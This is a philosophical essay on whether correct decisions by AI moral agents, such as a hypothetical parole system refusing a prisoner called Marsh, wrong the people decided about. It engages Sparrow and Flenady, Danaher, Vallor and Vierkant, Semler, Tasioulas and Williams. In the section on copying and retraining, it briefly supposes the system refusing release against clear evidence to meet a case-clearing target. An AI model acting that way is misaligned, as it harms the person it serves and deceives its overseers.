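A parole system can print a page of reasons in a second. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this page justifies nothing until a person accepts responsibility for it:

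1. To assert something is to act, and to take on responsibility for defending the claim.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert anything.
4. Words that nobody asserts do not justify a belief or an action.
5. Therefore a machine's output justifies nothing unless a person vouches for it.

The first premise comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what these words commit a speaker to. In another example, a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it only labels things, as a measuring instrument does. It doesn't commit itself to the thing being coloured, or to its not being green.

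Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby. The parole system's output could similarly be good evidence that Marsh doesn't meet the conditions for release, so it seems too strong to say that the output justifies nothing. But no one has claimed that Marsh doesn't meet them. Marsh could challenge a person who made that claim, and that person would have to defend or withdraw it. An official who replies that "the machine said so" is giving an excuse, not a justification.

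An official with the right expertise can vouch for a machine, and the paper allows that a good track record may be enough, without a full explanation of how the machine works. This is more convincing for a weather forecast than for a parole decision, because Marsh can't learn why the system refused this application from its good record with other prisoners, or from the signature of an official who never looked into the reasons. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about war, arguing that an AI that only draws up lists of targets is no less troubling if soldiers attack the targets as a matter of routine.

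Their second premise, about what machines can be, comes from a near consensus among writers on AI ethics. They illustrate it by saying that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and AI agents now act on much of what they say, so only the point about responsibility still has much force. An AI system that was responsible for its actions would also be responsible for its assertions. It could tell Marsh why it refused, and Marsh could hold it to that explanation, so the testimony gap would close along with the responsibility gap.

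However, Sparrow and Flenady argue that no machine will qualify. They say we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to think of them as feeling remorse, as opposed to irritation at the trouble they have caused themselves. We tell the two apart by people's faces, tone of voice and movements. If someone told us that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse, we would have no idea what would make this true. Following Wittgenstein, they present this as a point about the concept of remorse and not merely about our lack of evidence, so they think no amount of behaviour by a machine would be enough.

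They acknowledge that this is controversial but say their main argument doesn't depend on it, since any reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support that argument. The claim matters to Marsh, though, because it would make the missing feature much harder to supply. It also seems doubtful. Some people with facial paralysis can still show remorse, and we can recognise it in a letter from someone we have never met. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we understand these cases only because we first learned about remorse from ordinary faces and voices. But then the concept can extend beyond the cases we learned it from, and it is unclear why it could not extend to machines. Even if remorse does require an expressive body, engineers could try to build one, so requiring such a body is not the same as requiring a human being.

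### What victims want from blame

Even if the system is responsible for refusing Marsh and can explain why, Marsh may still want to hold it to account. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes two things that victims might find missing, compensation and someone who deserves punishment. Governments can arrange compensation through insurance funds or by making companies pay whether or not they were careless.

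Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people want punishment to match how blameworthy the offender was, even if they say its purpose is deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. The robots will probably lack the mental capacities that make a person culpable, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap.

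Danaher doesn't offer this gap as an objection to robots, and one of his worries is that people will find a scapegoat. In these cases nobody who deserves punishment escapes it, so the gap isn't a dignity objection either. Wanting to see someone suffer doesn't give Marsh a right to it. An AI moral agent could be culpable, so it might be a proper target for blame, but people might not find punishing it satisfying. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

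Vallor and Vierkant give a better reason for wanting the wrongdoer to be exposed to blame. They favour the view that blame helps to make people better moral agents. On this view, being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking, that people maintain partly through the reactions of others. Vallor and Vierkant deny that the problem with machines is mainly that nobody understands or controls them. We still hold a doctor responsible for missing a diagnosis, though she may have no idea why she missed it and may even invent an explanation without realising it.

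Blame can do this only if the person we blame is vulnerable to it. The doctor may have to face an angry patient, feel ashamed, or lose her reputation. Suppose the patient instead gets a diagnosis from an automated system, and a doctor only checks samples of its results. The machine feels no shame, and the doctor has never met the patient. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little, so none of them is as exposed to the patient's reaction as a single doctor would be. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap.

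They also point out that people can owe an answer without being to blame. Suppose you borrow a friend's car, park it safely, and see a passing driver scrape it. You owe your friend an explanation and perhaps help with the police report, although you did nothing wrong. Marsh could similarly demand that the parole officials explain what happened, rehear the case quickly, and make changes to prevent a repeat. These are much of what a wrongly held prisoner needs, and officials can provide them whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

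Semler thinks that a moral agent without feelings would be fully responsible but could not give victims everything people want when they blame someone. It could admit that it did wrong, wish that it had acted differently, and change its behaviour, but it could not feel guilty. She compares it to a company that spills oil. The company can pay for the damage and review its safety procedures, but people also want someone to feel bad about what happened.

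### Guilt without pain

The Gradient's essay argues that suffering matters much less than this. It proposes that engineers give military robots "machine guilt", a state in which the robot registers that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then revises how it judges similar acts. The robot need not suffer during this process. Since punishment may by definition involve harm, the essay uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

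People usually defend punishment by saying that it deters crime, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches the offender a lesson. According to the essay, punishment* could do all of this. Human offenders may need the pain of guilt to learn, but it is better if a robot can learn without it. If the only reason left to punish is a desire to see the wrongdoer in pain, the essay argues, this should make us question how we punish humans.

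It also cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie refereed a game. Participants had to find seven items and all found more, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65 per cent of them held it accountable to some degree, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. An experimenter was secretly controlling Robovie, so the result is evidence of how readily people blame a robot, not of whether any robot deserves it. Danaher warns that companies might try to avoid blame by designing robots to attract it.

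The essay makes a good case that deterrence and learning don't require suffering, but these benefits mostly go to people other than Marsh. It even allows that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone points out a mistake, which would make punishment* unnecessary. Marsh might care more about condemnation, because condemning the refusal acknowledges that it wronged Marsh. The system has to understand and accept the condemnation for it to be more than a ceremony. This requires moral agency but does not obviously require the capacity to feel pain.

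Companies are a useful precedent because we already hold them responsible, although they feel nothing. According to Semler, the philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a working equivalent of guilt. It can accept that it was responsible, turn its anger and attention on its own failures, compensate the victims and change whatever led to the wrong. Semler agrees that this makes companies genuinely responsible and would do the same for AI moral agents. But she thinks we sometimes care whether anyone actually feels the guilt.

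Corporate responsibility is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because companies are made up of people. An executive can feel ashamed of what the company did and resign, and victims often direct their anger at such individuals. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) treats the responsibility gap as one of two older problems, either how to divide responsibility among the many people involved or whether a group can be responsible as a group. An AI moral agent that decided alone would fit neither, because it would be a single agent. It could be responsible in its own right, but there would be no individuals inside it to feel ashamed.

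### Copying, retraining and deleting the wrongdoer

Suppose the system is a full moral agent and wrongs Marsh. It knows that the evidence clearly supports release, but it refuses because it has a target for clearing cases and a refusal takes less work than a plan for release. Marsh spends another year in prison before a court overturns the decision. If the parole service had left the system unchanged, it could now explain what it did and admit that it was wrong, but people rarely leave software unchanged for a year.

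The service might have copied the system to forty other offices. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether to hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. If the service made the copies before Marsh's hearing, the answer should be no. The copies have the same character as the system that refused Marsh, which is a good reason to check their decisions, but none of them made the decision about Marsh. If the service made them afterwards, all of them remember refusing Marsh, and each has as good a claim as the others to be the system that did it. Any of them could explain the decision, but punishing one would leave the rest untouched, and Marsh would have little use for an apology from each of them.

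Copying can also make it harder to find the humans in charge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how AI agents create further agents, each acting without supervision by the person legally responsible for it. That person may not even know the new agent exists.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will have to solve two problems of identity. It must connect an AI's actions to some human (thin identity), and it must distinguish AI agents from one another as lasting agents with coherent goals (thick identity). They think thin identity is not enough, because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. If a supermarket employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law needs to be able to punish the employee and not only the supermarket chain. Likewise, a penalty that falls on the wrong AI won't deter the one that did the harm.

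Their solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues stress that none of this depends on AIs being conscious. Marsh could sue an A-corp, which would still exist after the system had made copies of itself. But the AIs running it by then might not include the one that refused Marsh. In that case, the company could pay compensation but couldn't explain that system's reasoning.

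Retraining raises a different problem. After the court's ruling, engineers might change the system so that it would now release someone like Marsh. This would protect future prisoners, but it might leave Marsh with no one to blame. If the system remembers the refusal and now understands why it was wrong, it resembles a reformed offender, who can still apologise for an old crime. If the engineers erased its memory and replaced its values, the result would be a successor with no more to apologise for than a new member of the board. On Vallor and Vierkant's view, blame improves agents by getting them to understand what they did. Retraining can change a system's behaviour without that understanding, so the normal way to fix a faulty system might also remove the only party that could answer for the fault.

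Deleting the system would certainly do so. Human judges die too, and this doesn't make their earlier decisions an affront to dignity. But a parole service can't erase a board member whose decision embarrasses it, whereas it could delete an AI system before Marsh's lawyer had a chance to question it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI agents are hard to hold accountable partly because they lack the "identity friction" on which human accountability depends. People can't easily shed their bodies and their pasts. The service could create some of this friction by retiring the system but preserving it, with its memory of the case, until Marsh had been able to challenge the decision.

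In each of these cases, Marsh can still blame the officials who chose to copy, retrain or delete the system if they did it carelessly or to hide something. But this blame would be for how they handled the system after the refusal, not for the refusal itself.

### Whether Marsh has a right to remorse

If the system were a full moral agent, someone would be responsible for the refusal and could stand behind the reasons for it, which would close both the responsibility gap and the testimony gap. For Marsh to get an answer a year later, the system would also have to survive as the same agent, but that depends on how the service treats it, not on any further mental capacity. Penalties could deter it only if it had something to lose, though deterrence protects future prisoners more than it shows respect for Marsh.

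That leaves remorse, which the system couldn't offer unless it had feelings. The substitution test in reverse suggests that Marsh has no right to it. Suppose a human board member made the same wrong decision, later admitted it, explained it honestly and worked hard to get Marsh released, but felt nothing. Marsh might think her cold, but could hardly say that her lack of feeling made the decision an affront to dignity. A court can order officials to give reasons or pay compensation, but it can't order them to feel sorry. As Schmitz and Bryson note, officials who follow the rules of their office carry little or no blame for what they decide, so people can't rely on getting remorse from human institutions either.

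Remorse may matter more when a machine wrongly kills someone. The victim's family can't ask for a rehearing, and an explanation may be little comfort. Real sorrow over the death could be the most anyone can still give them, and a machine without feelings couldn't give it.

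## Role reversal, equal standing and felt concern

Suppose the parole system were a full moral agent that could explain its refusal and accept responsibility for it. Marsh might still object that the system will never be in a prisoner's position. It can't go to prison, and it doesn't have a short life from which to lose four years. The members of the parole board could be imprisoned, though that's unlikely, and all of them will grow old and die.

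On this view, a decider must be a moral agent and also share something of the decision subject's situation. Some writers say the decider must live under the same law, and others say it must be mortal or have feelings. Humans seem to meet these conditions and machines don't, so one of the conditions might supply the relationship that the humans-only argument needs.

### Judges who live under the same law

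The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend a condition they call role-reversibility. Whoever passes judgment should be someone who could, in other circumstances, have had to face it. They think this gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

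1. In a democracy people rule themselves, so those who judge others under a rule should be liable to judgment under the same rule.
2. Human judges and jurors are liable in this way.
3. AI systems are not.
4. Therefore a democracy should keep certain judgments for humans, even if an AI system would decide every case identically.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim it is why juries first arose. Suppose a jury has to decide whether a frightened homeowner used reasonable force against a burglar. No statute specifies exactly how much force is reasonable, so the jurors have to work out what the law can fairly require of someone in that position, which any of them might be in one day.

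The argument is about democracy, but it also gives the person being judged grounds for complaint. A landowner who jails poachers for hunting in a forest where he hunts freely treats them as his inferiors, even if they are all guilty. Marsh could say something similar about a system that keeps people in cells but can never be jailed itself. But the comparison is not exact. The landowner's exemption is insulting because he enjoys what he denies to others, and an AI system gains no such privilege from being unable to go to prison.

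In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters only because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones. One such end might be restraint. People who could face a harsh rule themselves have a reason not to apply it harshly, but a machine that already decides as well as a restrained human doesn't need that reason.

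Self-rule is harder to secure by other means. If elected legislators write precise conditions for release and the parole system only applies them, citizens still rule themselves much as before. But if the conditions are vague, whoever applies them partly decides what they mean. The case for role-reversibility is therefore stronger for the homeowner's jury than for a parole hearing with a fixed list of conditions.

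### How exposed human judges are

Many human judges could never be subject to the kind of decision they make. An adult magistrate in a youth court can't stand trial there. A judge who hears deportation cases is usually a citizen and so can't be deported. Judges in London have long heard final appeals from several Caribbean countries, including appeals against death sentences, although Britain stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s. Some people object to the London appeals as a relic of empire, but hardly anyone thinks that a youth magistrate's correct verdict violates a teenager's dignity.

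A defender of role-reversibility could answer that judges only need to be subject to the law as a whole. The magistrate was once a child and could still face prosecution as an adult. This condition is more reasonable but also easier for a machine to meet, because a legislature could make an AI system answerable to some laws without making it much like Marsh.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that machines could qualify. They say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it "incorporates robo-defendants". The third premise of their argument is therefore a claim about current law, and a change in the law could make it false.

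Their later work seems less open to this. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility encourages mercy, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A juror who thinks "that could have been me" may well be more lenient. But if that thought is what encourages mercy, a robot judge that could itself become a defendant might have the same thought. Perhaps they mean only that nobody can reduce mercy to a procedure. An AI moral agent might then still show mercy, since a moral agent does more than follow a procedure.

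Some mercy can be written into rules. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. He also points out that philosophers disagree about whether judges should show mercy at all. Kant thought that mercy towards offenders was nearly always the greatest injustice, so people who take their idea of dignity from him can't easily complain that a machine is merciless.

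People also usually ask for mercy without being owed it. If so, Marsh has no right to leniency, but might still want a decider capable of it, so that asking would not be pointless.

### Reciprocity between judge and judged

Tasioulas has his own account of what a person loses when a machine applies the law correctly. He understands the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements, such as that laws be public, clear and reasonably stable, and that officials decide cases by the laws they have announced. He thinks these requirements mainly serve to respect rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's desires, weigh the reasons for and against an act, and follow one's own judgment. People can use this capacity to plan their lives only if they know which laws officials will apply.

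Officials exercise the same capacity when they commit themselves to applying those laws. Tasioulas calls this reciprocity and illustrates it with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and rush off to the next patient. A free doctor discusses the illness with the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The free patient takes part in the cure as well as benefiting from it.

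Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's training to machine learning, and the free doctor's partnership with the patient to a trial, where the parties argue that what they did was lawful and the judge weighs and answers their arguments. He thinks the value of this exchange doesn't depend much on whether the judge gets the answer right. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with want a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something valuable.

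This argument is about AI systems without rational autonomy. Tasioulas says that today's systems lack it, as would the more general AI that Stuart Russell expects, which might turn everything into paper clips without considering whether they were worth making. An AI moral agent could consider whether its goals were worth pursuing. In a note, Tasioulas himself wonders why a truly superintelligent system would fail to recognise objective values.

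It is less clear that an AI moral agent could take part in every kind of reciprocity he describes. He distinguishes two levels. At the one he calls cosmopolitan, human beings use reason to bring their conduct into line with what they ought to do. At the other, members of a political community use reason to bring their conduct into line with their community's laws. He sees the jury as a way to extend reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens judge.

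Although Tasioulas describes the cosmopolitan level as a relationship between humans, his argument for its value depends only on the capacity to reason. An AI system that could reason about what it ought to do would meet that requirement. At the political level, the system would also have to belong to Marsh's community. The judges in London who hear Caribbean prisoners' appeals are human, but they don't belong to the prisoners' communities. This may explain some of the resentment of those appeals, which suggests that political reciprocity matters to people. But communities can admit new members, and the capacity for reason that Tasioulas describes gives no ground for refusing all AI systems.

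Critics reply that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, while real judges often decide first and find reasons later. He answers that reciprocity is at least possible in human judgment, so people can reasonably hope for it, whereas hoping for it from an AI tool would make no sense. This is a fair defence of a careless parole board, but it would apply equally to an AI moral agent that sometimes failed to listen.

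Tasioulas doesn't treat reciprocity as decisive either. He would weigh it against gains in consistency and speed for each proposal, and he thinks it loses much or even all of its value when the law is grossly unjust.

### Whether the decider must be mortal

In his UN report, Heyns argued that machines should not have "life and death powers over humans" because they lack morality and mortality. It can seem obvious that a being that cannot die should not decide who dies. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes Heyns and replies that our intuitions change if we imagine a friendly robot protecting a friendly human from an enemy. They probably do, but this may only mean that saving someone's life outweighs the objection.

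In a later passage that Haiden quotes, Heyns wrote that "bloodless entities" should not decide whether to spill human blood. Haiden points out that blood itself can't be what matters, so we need some other reason why only a mortal should have this power.

Shared danger is one possible reason why it might matter that whoever decides to kill is mortal. A soldier who shoots at an enemy may get shot, and this can make the killing seem fairer. But being mortal doesn't put anyone in danger from the person they kill. A drone operator on another continent is as mortal as an infantryman but runs no risk from the target, and neither does a judge from a prisoner they sentence to death.

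A better reason is that mortality may teach people what death takes away. That could matter in Marsh's case too, because four years is a large part of a human life but might seem trivial to a being that expected to last forever. But people learn about death by losing others and by having plans they know death will interrupt. A machine could have plans too, and if it had no backup, destroying it would end them for good. If it cared about those plans, it would be mortal in the sense that seems to matter.

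Engineers might have good reasons not to build a mortal machine. People who are afraid of dying sometimes shoot too soon, and Haiden counts it as an advantage of autonomous weapons that they would not fire out of fear for their lives. An army that insisted on mortal machines might get some of that fear along with the understanding. Even so, a machine could be mortal, and requiring mortality would rule out only machines that engineers can always restore.

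### Semler's principle of indifference

Semler argues that an AI system could be a full moral agent and still be the wrong one to decide. She summarises the argument in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) and gives it in full in her thesis. It begins with a principle she calls Indifference: in every moral decision, we should be indifferent between a human moral agent and an artificial one.

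Indifference is appealing because we have no reason to prefer one human doctor to another who is equally skilled and equally good at moral reasoning. Preferring a human to an equally good AI system just because the human is human looks like speciesism, an unjustified bias towards one's own species. Semler rejects Indifference without relying on this bias or claiming that humans make better decisions. She assumes that the artificial agents are just as competent but are not phenomenally conscious, and thinks that two important differences follow.

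The first asymmetry is in moral status. If only conscious beings can be moral patients, as many philosophers hold, these artificial agents could wrong us, but we could not wrong them. An artificial agent would then have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of a person's rights, since it would have no interests to weigh against those rights. Semler says that Kantians, for whom duties and dignity go together, could reject this asymmetry and still accept the other one.

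The other difference is in feeling. An artificial agent could know that breaking a promise would upset someone and treat that as a reason to keep it, but it would not feel sad for that person, or guilty if it broke the promise.

These asymmetries affect which relationships people could have with an artificial agent. The agent would have duties to people who had none to it, and Semler thinks this makes any relationship between them deeply unequal. Unequal relationships can still be valuable, but they differ in kind from equal ones. The relationship between a father and his young daughter is valuable, for example, even though he may take away her phone and she may not take his.

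Friendship and love also require both sides to feel something. Someone who learns that a partner only pretended to love them will conclude that the relationship wasn't genuine. Semler applies this to people who say they love their companions on Replika, a chatbot app. She accepts that their feelings are sincere and may do them good, but compares the relationship to a fan's attachment to a celebrity. She thinks that people could trust an artificial moral agent to take their secrets seriously, and that it would be a better companion in that respect, but that it still could not be their friend.

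An artificial agent's lack of feeling also limits how people could hold it responsible, since it could not feel the guilt they sometimes want from a wrongdoer. Semler concludes that we have reason to prefer a human when a decision calls for a genuine relationship or someone who can feel bad about getting it wrong.

### The mechanic, the commander and the juror

In Semler's first case, Mel's car has broken down, and she asks a mechanic to let her jump the queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh her request against the claims of other customers. Semler thinks it doesn't matter whether the mechanic is human, as long as Mel can plead her case to a moral agent who will consider it properly. If the mechanic treats her unfairly, she might deserve some compensation, but she doesn't need the mechanic to feel remorse.

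The second is a military commander who must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that might kill her. An artificial commander would take account of all the same facts, but Semler still thinks Eleanor should have a human commander. A military unit depends on mutual trust and solidarity, and we expect a commander to feel how serious such a decision is and to live with the result.

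These cases lead Semler to revise her principle. We should be indifferent between human and artificial moral agents only "when moral agency is all that matters". She admits this is rarely strictly true. A conversation with the mechanic might be the only company Mel has that day, and a human might offer her comfort that a machine could not. But Semler doesn't think this matters enough to require a human mechanic.

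In her third case, the juror, Semler thinks that we should always prefer a human, even though sympathy or dislike would not distract an artificial juror. Juries are supposed to consist of the defendant's peers, and she argues that an artificial agent would be a peer only as a fellow moral agent. It could not take part in blame as people do, and it could never be in the defendant's place, a point for which she relies on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson.

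Doctors fall in between. Semler thinks moral agency may be enough for a screening or a single appointment. A patient who needs years of treatment may reasonably want a doctor who feels how serious the illness is, even if the medical advice is the same.

### Whether a decider owes anyone felt concern

The commander case depends on features that many real commanders lack. A general at headquarters may send thousands of soldiers into danger without having met any of them. The general isn't in it together with Eleanor in any ordinary sense, and might be untroubled by her death. If her dignity requires a commander who feels the weight of the decision, much ordinary military command violates it. If it doesn't, the case for a human commander depends more on what makes a good unit than on what Eleanor is owed.

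Courts exclude jurors who have a close relationship with the defendant, so it is odd to require jurors to be capable of such relationships. Semler accepts that love or compassion could cloud a juror's judgment, but she thinks the capacity for relationships still matters because it is part of being an equal member of the moral community.

But unequal standing does not always make a judgment demeaning. Until 1948, the House of Lords tried British nobles accused of serious crimes, on the principle that only their peers should judge them. Hardly anyone now thinks that ordinary jurors demean a duke by convicting him. Semler could reply that the duke and the jurors differ only in rank, while an artificial juror would have no moral status at all. That difference is much deeper, but she would still have to explain why it makes the verdict degrading. The most plausible explanation is that the artificial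 juror has nothing at stake in how courts treat defendants, which is the role-reversal objection again.

Haiden has an example that helps with the question of feeling. A newspaper sends a critic who has no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She works hard and means well, but Haiden still thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist. He adds that the pianist might see it differently, for instance if the critic had many readers and was likely to help his career. If the concert hall hired a piano tuner who cared nothing for music but tuned the piano perfectly, it would be strange for the pianist to feel insulted, because appreciating the performance is part of a critic's job but not a tuner's.

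Similarly, only certain roles may require felt concern. Being a friend requires it, and perhaps so does being the doctor who looks after a dying patient, but being a juror doesn't seem to. If a juror weighs the evidence carefully and reaches the right verdict for the right reasons, the defendant has no more claim to the juror's feelings than Marsh had to a board member's remorse.

Parole is more like jury service than friendship in this respect. Marsh will probably meet the board once. The decision matters a great deal to Marsh, but that alone doesn't make the hearing a personal relationship.

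A refusal of parole also doesn't condemn anyone in the way that a conviction does. Tasioulas, in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that predictions of future crime can play a larger part in bail decisions than in sentencing, because bail decisions carry much less moral condemnation. If the board refuses Marsh parole because of the risk to the public, its decision is more like a bail decision, and Semler's reasons for wanting a peer have less force.

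### Making an AI system subject to law, loss and feeling

If these conditions do matter, an AI system might meet them. Legal liability would be the easiest to arrange. Companies already face prosecution, although they feel nothing, and a legislature could make AI systems subject to it too. This might meet the formal requirement of role-reversibility without serving its purpose. If the parole system didn't care what happened to it, its trial would be a formality. As Semler points out, nobody asks companies to serve on juries. A jury as a group isn't conscious either, but the jurors are, and she thinks that is enough.

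An AI defendant might also face different charges and penalties from a human one. An AI judge could risk deletion for tampering with its own code, for example, without risking ten years in prison. But the same sentence already affects people very differently. Ten years in prison is not the same loss for a man of twenty-five as for a man of eighty, yet the older man could still sit on the younger one's jury. Role-reversibility can more plausibly require that judge and judged each have something serious to lose, since it can't require that they would lose exactly the same things.

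That would require an AI system to have lasting aims that a penalty could frustrate. Semler assumes that frustrating them would not be a real loss for a system that felt nothing. But some philosophers think moral status doesn't require consciousness. If they are right, even an unfeeling system might have interests that a court could harm.

The requirement of feeling is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how to build a conscious machine or confirm that one is conscious. But it doesn't rule out a system just for being artificial. Semler's thesis compares human moral agents with artificial ones, but the 2025 summary restates Indifference as a comparison between conscious and non-conscious moral agents. A conscious AI system with interests of its own would remove the asymmetry in moral status. To remove the other asymmetry, it would also need the right kinds of feeling. A system that enjoyed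 solving puzzles but never felt guilt or sympathy would be conscious, but it could offer Eleanor little more than an unfeeling system could.

An AI system could meet some of these conditions without the others. A system immune from prosecution would fail Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test even if it could suffer. Semler's test requires feeling, so being liable to prosecution would not be enough to pass it. A system that met both conditions might still be outside Marsh's political community, as a foreign judge would be. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how engineers build it or how the law treats it, so none of the conditions supports the humans-only argument by identifying a relationship that only humans could have.

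Semler's conclusion is also weaker than the dignity objection, even for the unfeeling systems it covers. She argues that we have reason to prefer a human for certain decisions, but leaves open whether this reason could ground a right to a human decision. Marsh would need something like that right to claim that a correct refusal by an artificial moral agent was a wrong and not just second-best.

She is open to the idea that the answer sometimes depends on what the person concerned wants. A patient who cares about having a relationship with a doctor might have reason to choose a human even for a single appointment, while another might be happy with an artificial doctor for years. Prisoners don't choose who hears their cases, so the parole service would have to ask them whether they want a human, and then decide how long those who do should have to wait.

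## Being human as a condition in its own right

Suppose the parole system is a moral agent that has feelings, can stand trial and belongs to Marsh's political community. Marsh accepts all this but still asks for a human, giving no reason except that people should judge people.

In its purest form, the humans-only argument treats being human as a condition in its own right. Its defenders can't explain this condition by pointing to understanding, remorse or mortality, because a machine might have those, so they have to show that being human matters for some other reason. Some appeal to loyalty to our own kind, others to the life that human beings share, and others to religious teaching about what a human being is.

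An appeal to being human is a humans-only argument if it would still apply to an AI system that was a moral agent. If it rests on the claim that AI systems cannot be moral agents, it is a missing-feature argument.

### A judge from another planet

Machines are both non-human and artificial, and people can easily confuse objections to one trait with objections to the other. Semler opens her thesis with an imaginary being that can help separate them. TJ is an extraterrestrial, apparently stranded on Earth, who speaks English and gets on with people but has a body quite unlike ours that scientists don't yet understand. Before TJ can roam free, a group of philosophers has to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Semler hopes that thinking about TJ will remove some of the biases people bring to the same question about AI.

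Suppose the philosophers decide that TJ is a moral agent, and that over the next thirty years TJ earns a reputation for wisdom and fairness. The parole service asks TJ to hear Marsh's case, and TJ correctly refuses parole. If Marsh objected to the machine because it wasn't human, Marsh should object to TJ as well. If Marsh has no complaint against TJ, Marsh must have objected to the machine for some other reason.

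Semler also asks whether it would matter how TJ came to exist, whether by biological procreation, in a laboratory or through a magician's spell. Someone might accept TJ's decision and then reject it on learning that other extraterrestrials had built TJ in a laboratory. That person would be objecting to artificial beings, not to non-human ones. This objection would need its own defence, since the person would have learned nothing new about how TJ had treated Marsh.

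### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving special weight to human beings. He was writing mainly about how we treat animals. He argued that human beings matter more to us, and he didn't think we had to claim anything more than that. Critics often suppose that anyone who favours humans must think humans matter more in the scheme of things, but Williams replied that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could matter or fail to matter.

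If we hear that human beings are inside a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams concluded that "it's a human being" works as a reason in our moral thinking without resting on a further one. He thought the idea behind it was loyalty to one's species, or identity with it. We rarely put this into words because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

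Someone could build an argument about machines on this idea:

1. Loyalty to one's own species is a genuine moral reason.
2. People breach that loyalty if they leave the judgement of a human being to a non-human, however wise it is.
3. Therefore a non-human's decision on a grave matter wrongs a human decision subject, even when it is correct.

This argument requires the decision-maker to be human, even if AI systems could be moral agents. It therefore excludes TJ just as it excludes any machine, but allows any human to decide, including a board member with no conscience or compassion.

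Williams never applied his view to judges, but he imagined extraterrestrials who come to manage us. They are benevolent, reasonable and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, while others resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams warned the collaborators that fair-minded aliens might conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us, and that people who had given up all loyalty to their species might have to agree. He thought the only question left then would be "Which side are you on?"

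The story is a good reason not to let wise outsiders remake human life, but TJ isn't trying to do that. TJ applies laws humans wrote and works for a service humans could close. People who value running their own affairs can still appoint outsiders to particular posts. Several Pacific island states that gained independence still recruit judges from abroad.

The burning building example gives the second premise even less support. It shows that being human affects what we should do for someone, but not who has to do it. If TJ carried people out of the fire, nobody would have betrayed them. Similarly, Marsh's humanity may be a reason to take special care over the parole decision, and a non-human could take that care.

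### The charge of speciesism

The best-known objection to favouring humans is that it is speciesism, a prejudice comparable to racism. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where, according to *Science and Speciesism*, he attributed it to Richard Ryder. Singer thinks that to judge whether it is wrong to kill a being, we should look at its actual characteristics and not just its species. By the same reasoning, to judge whether TJ is fit to hear parole cases, we should look at TJ's abilities and character.

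Williams thought the comparison with racism failed. Few racists believed that someone's race was a sufficient reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or moral character. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually back it up with claims of this kind, true or false.

Williams also argued that our relations with animals differ from relations between human groups. A white man who thinks the only question about people of other races is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can ask questions of their own. Animals can't ask for a justification or understand one, so Williams thought the only possible question about them was how we should treat them.

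This part of his reply doesn't work against TJ or an AI moral agent, because either could ask Marsh why being human matters so much and argue with the answer. Williams himself wrote that if intelligent visitors arrived, anyone who thought it was just a question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. His defence of the human prejudice is strongest while no other creature can answer back. If a being can answer back, excluding it from a post because of its species looks much more like excluding someone from a jury because of their race.

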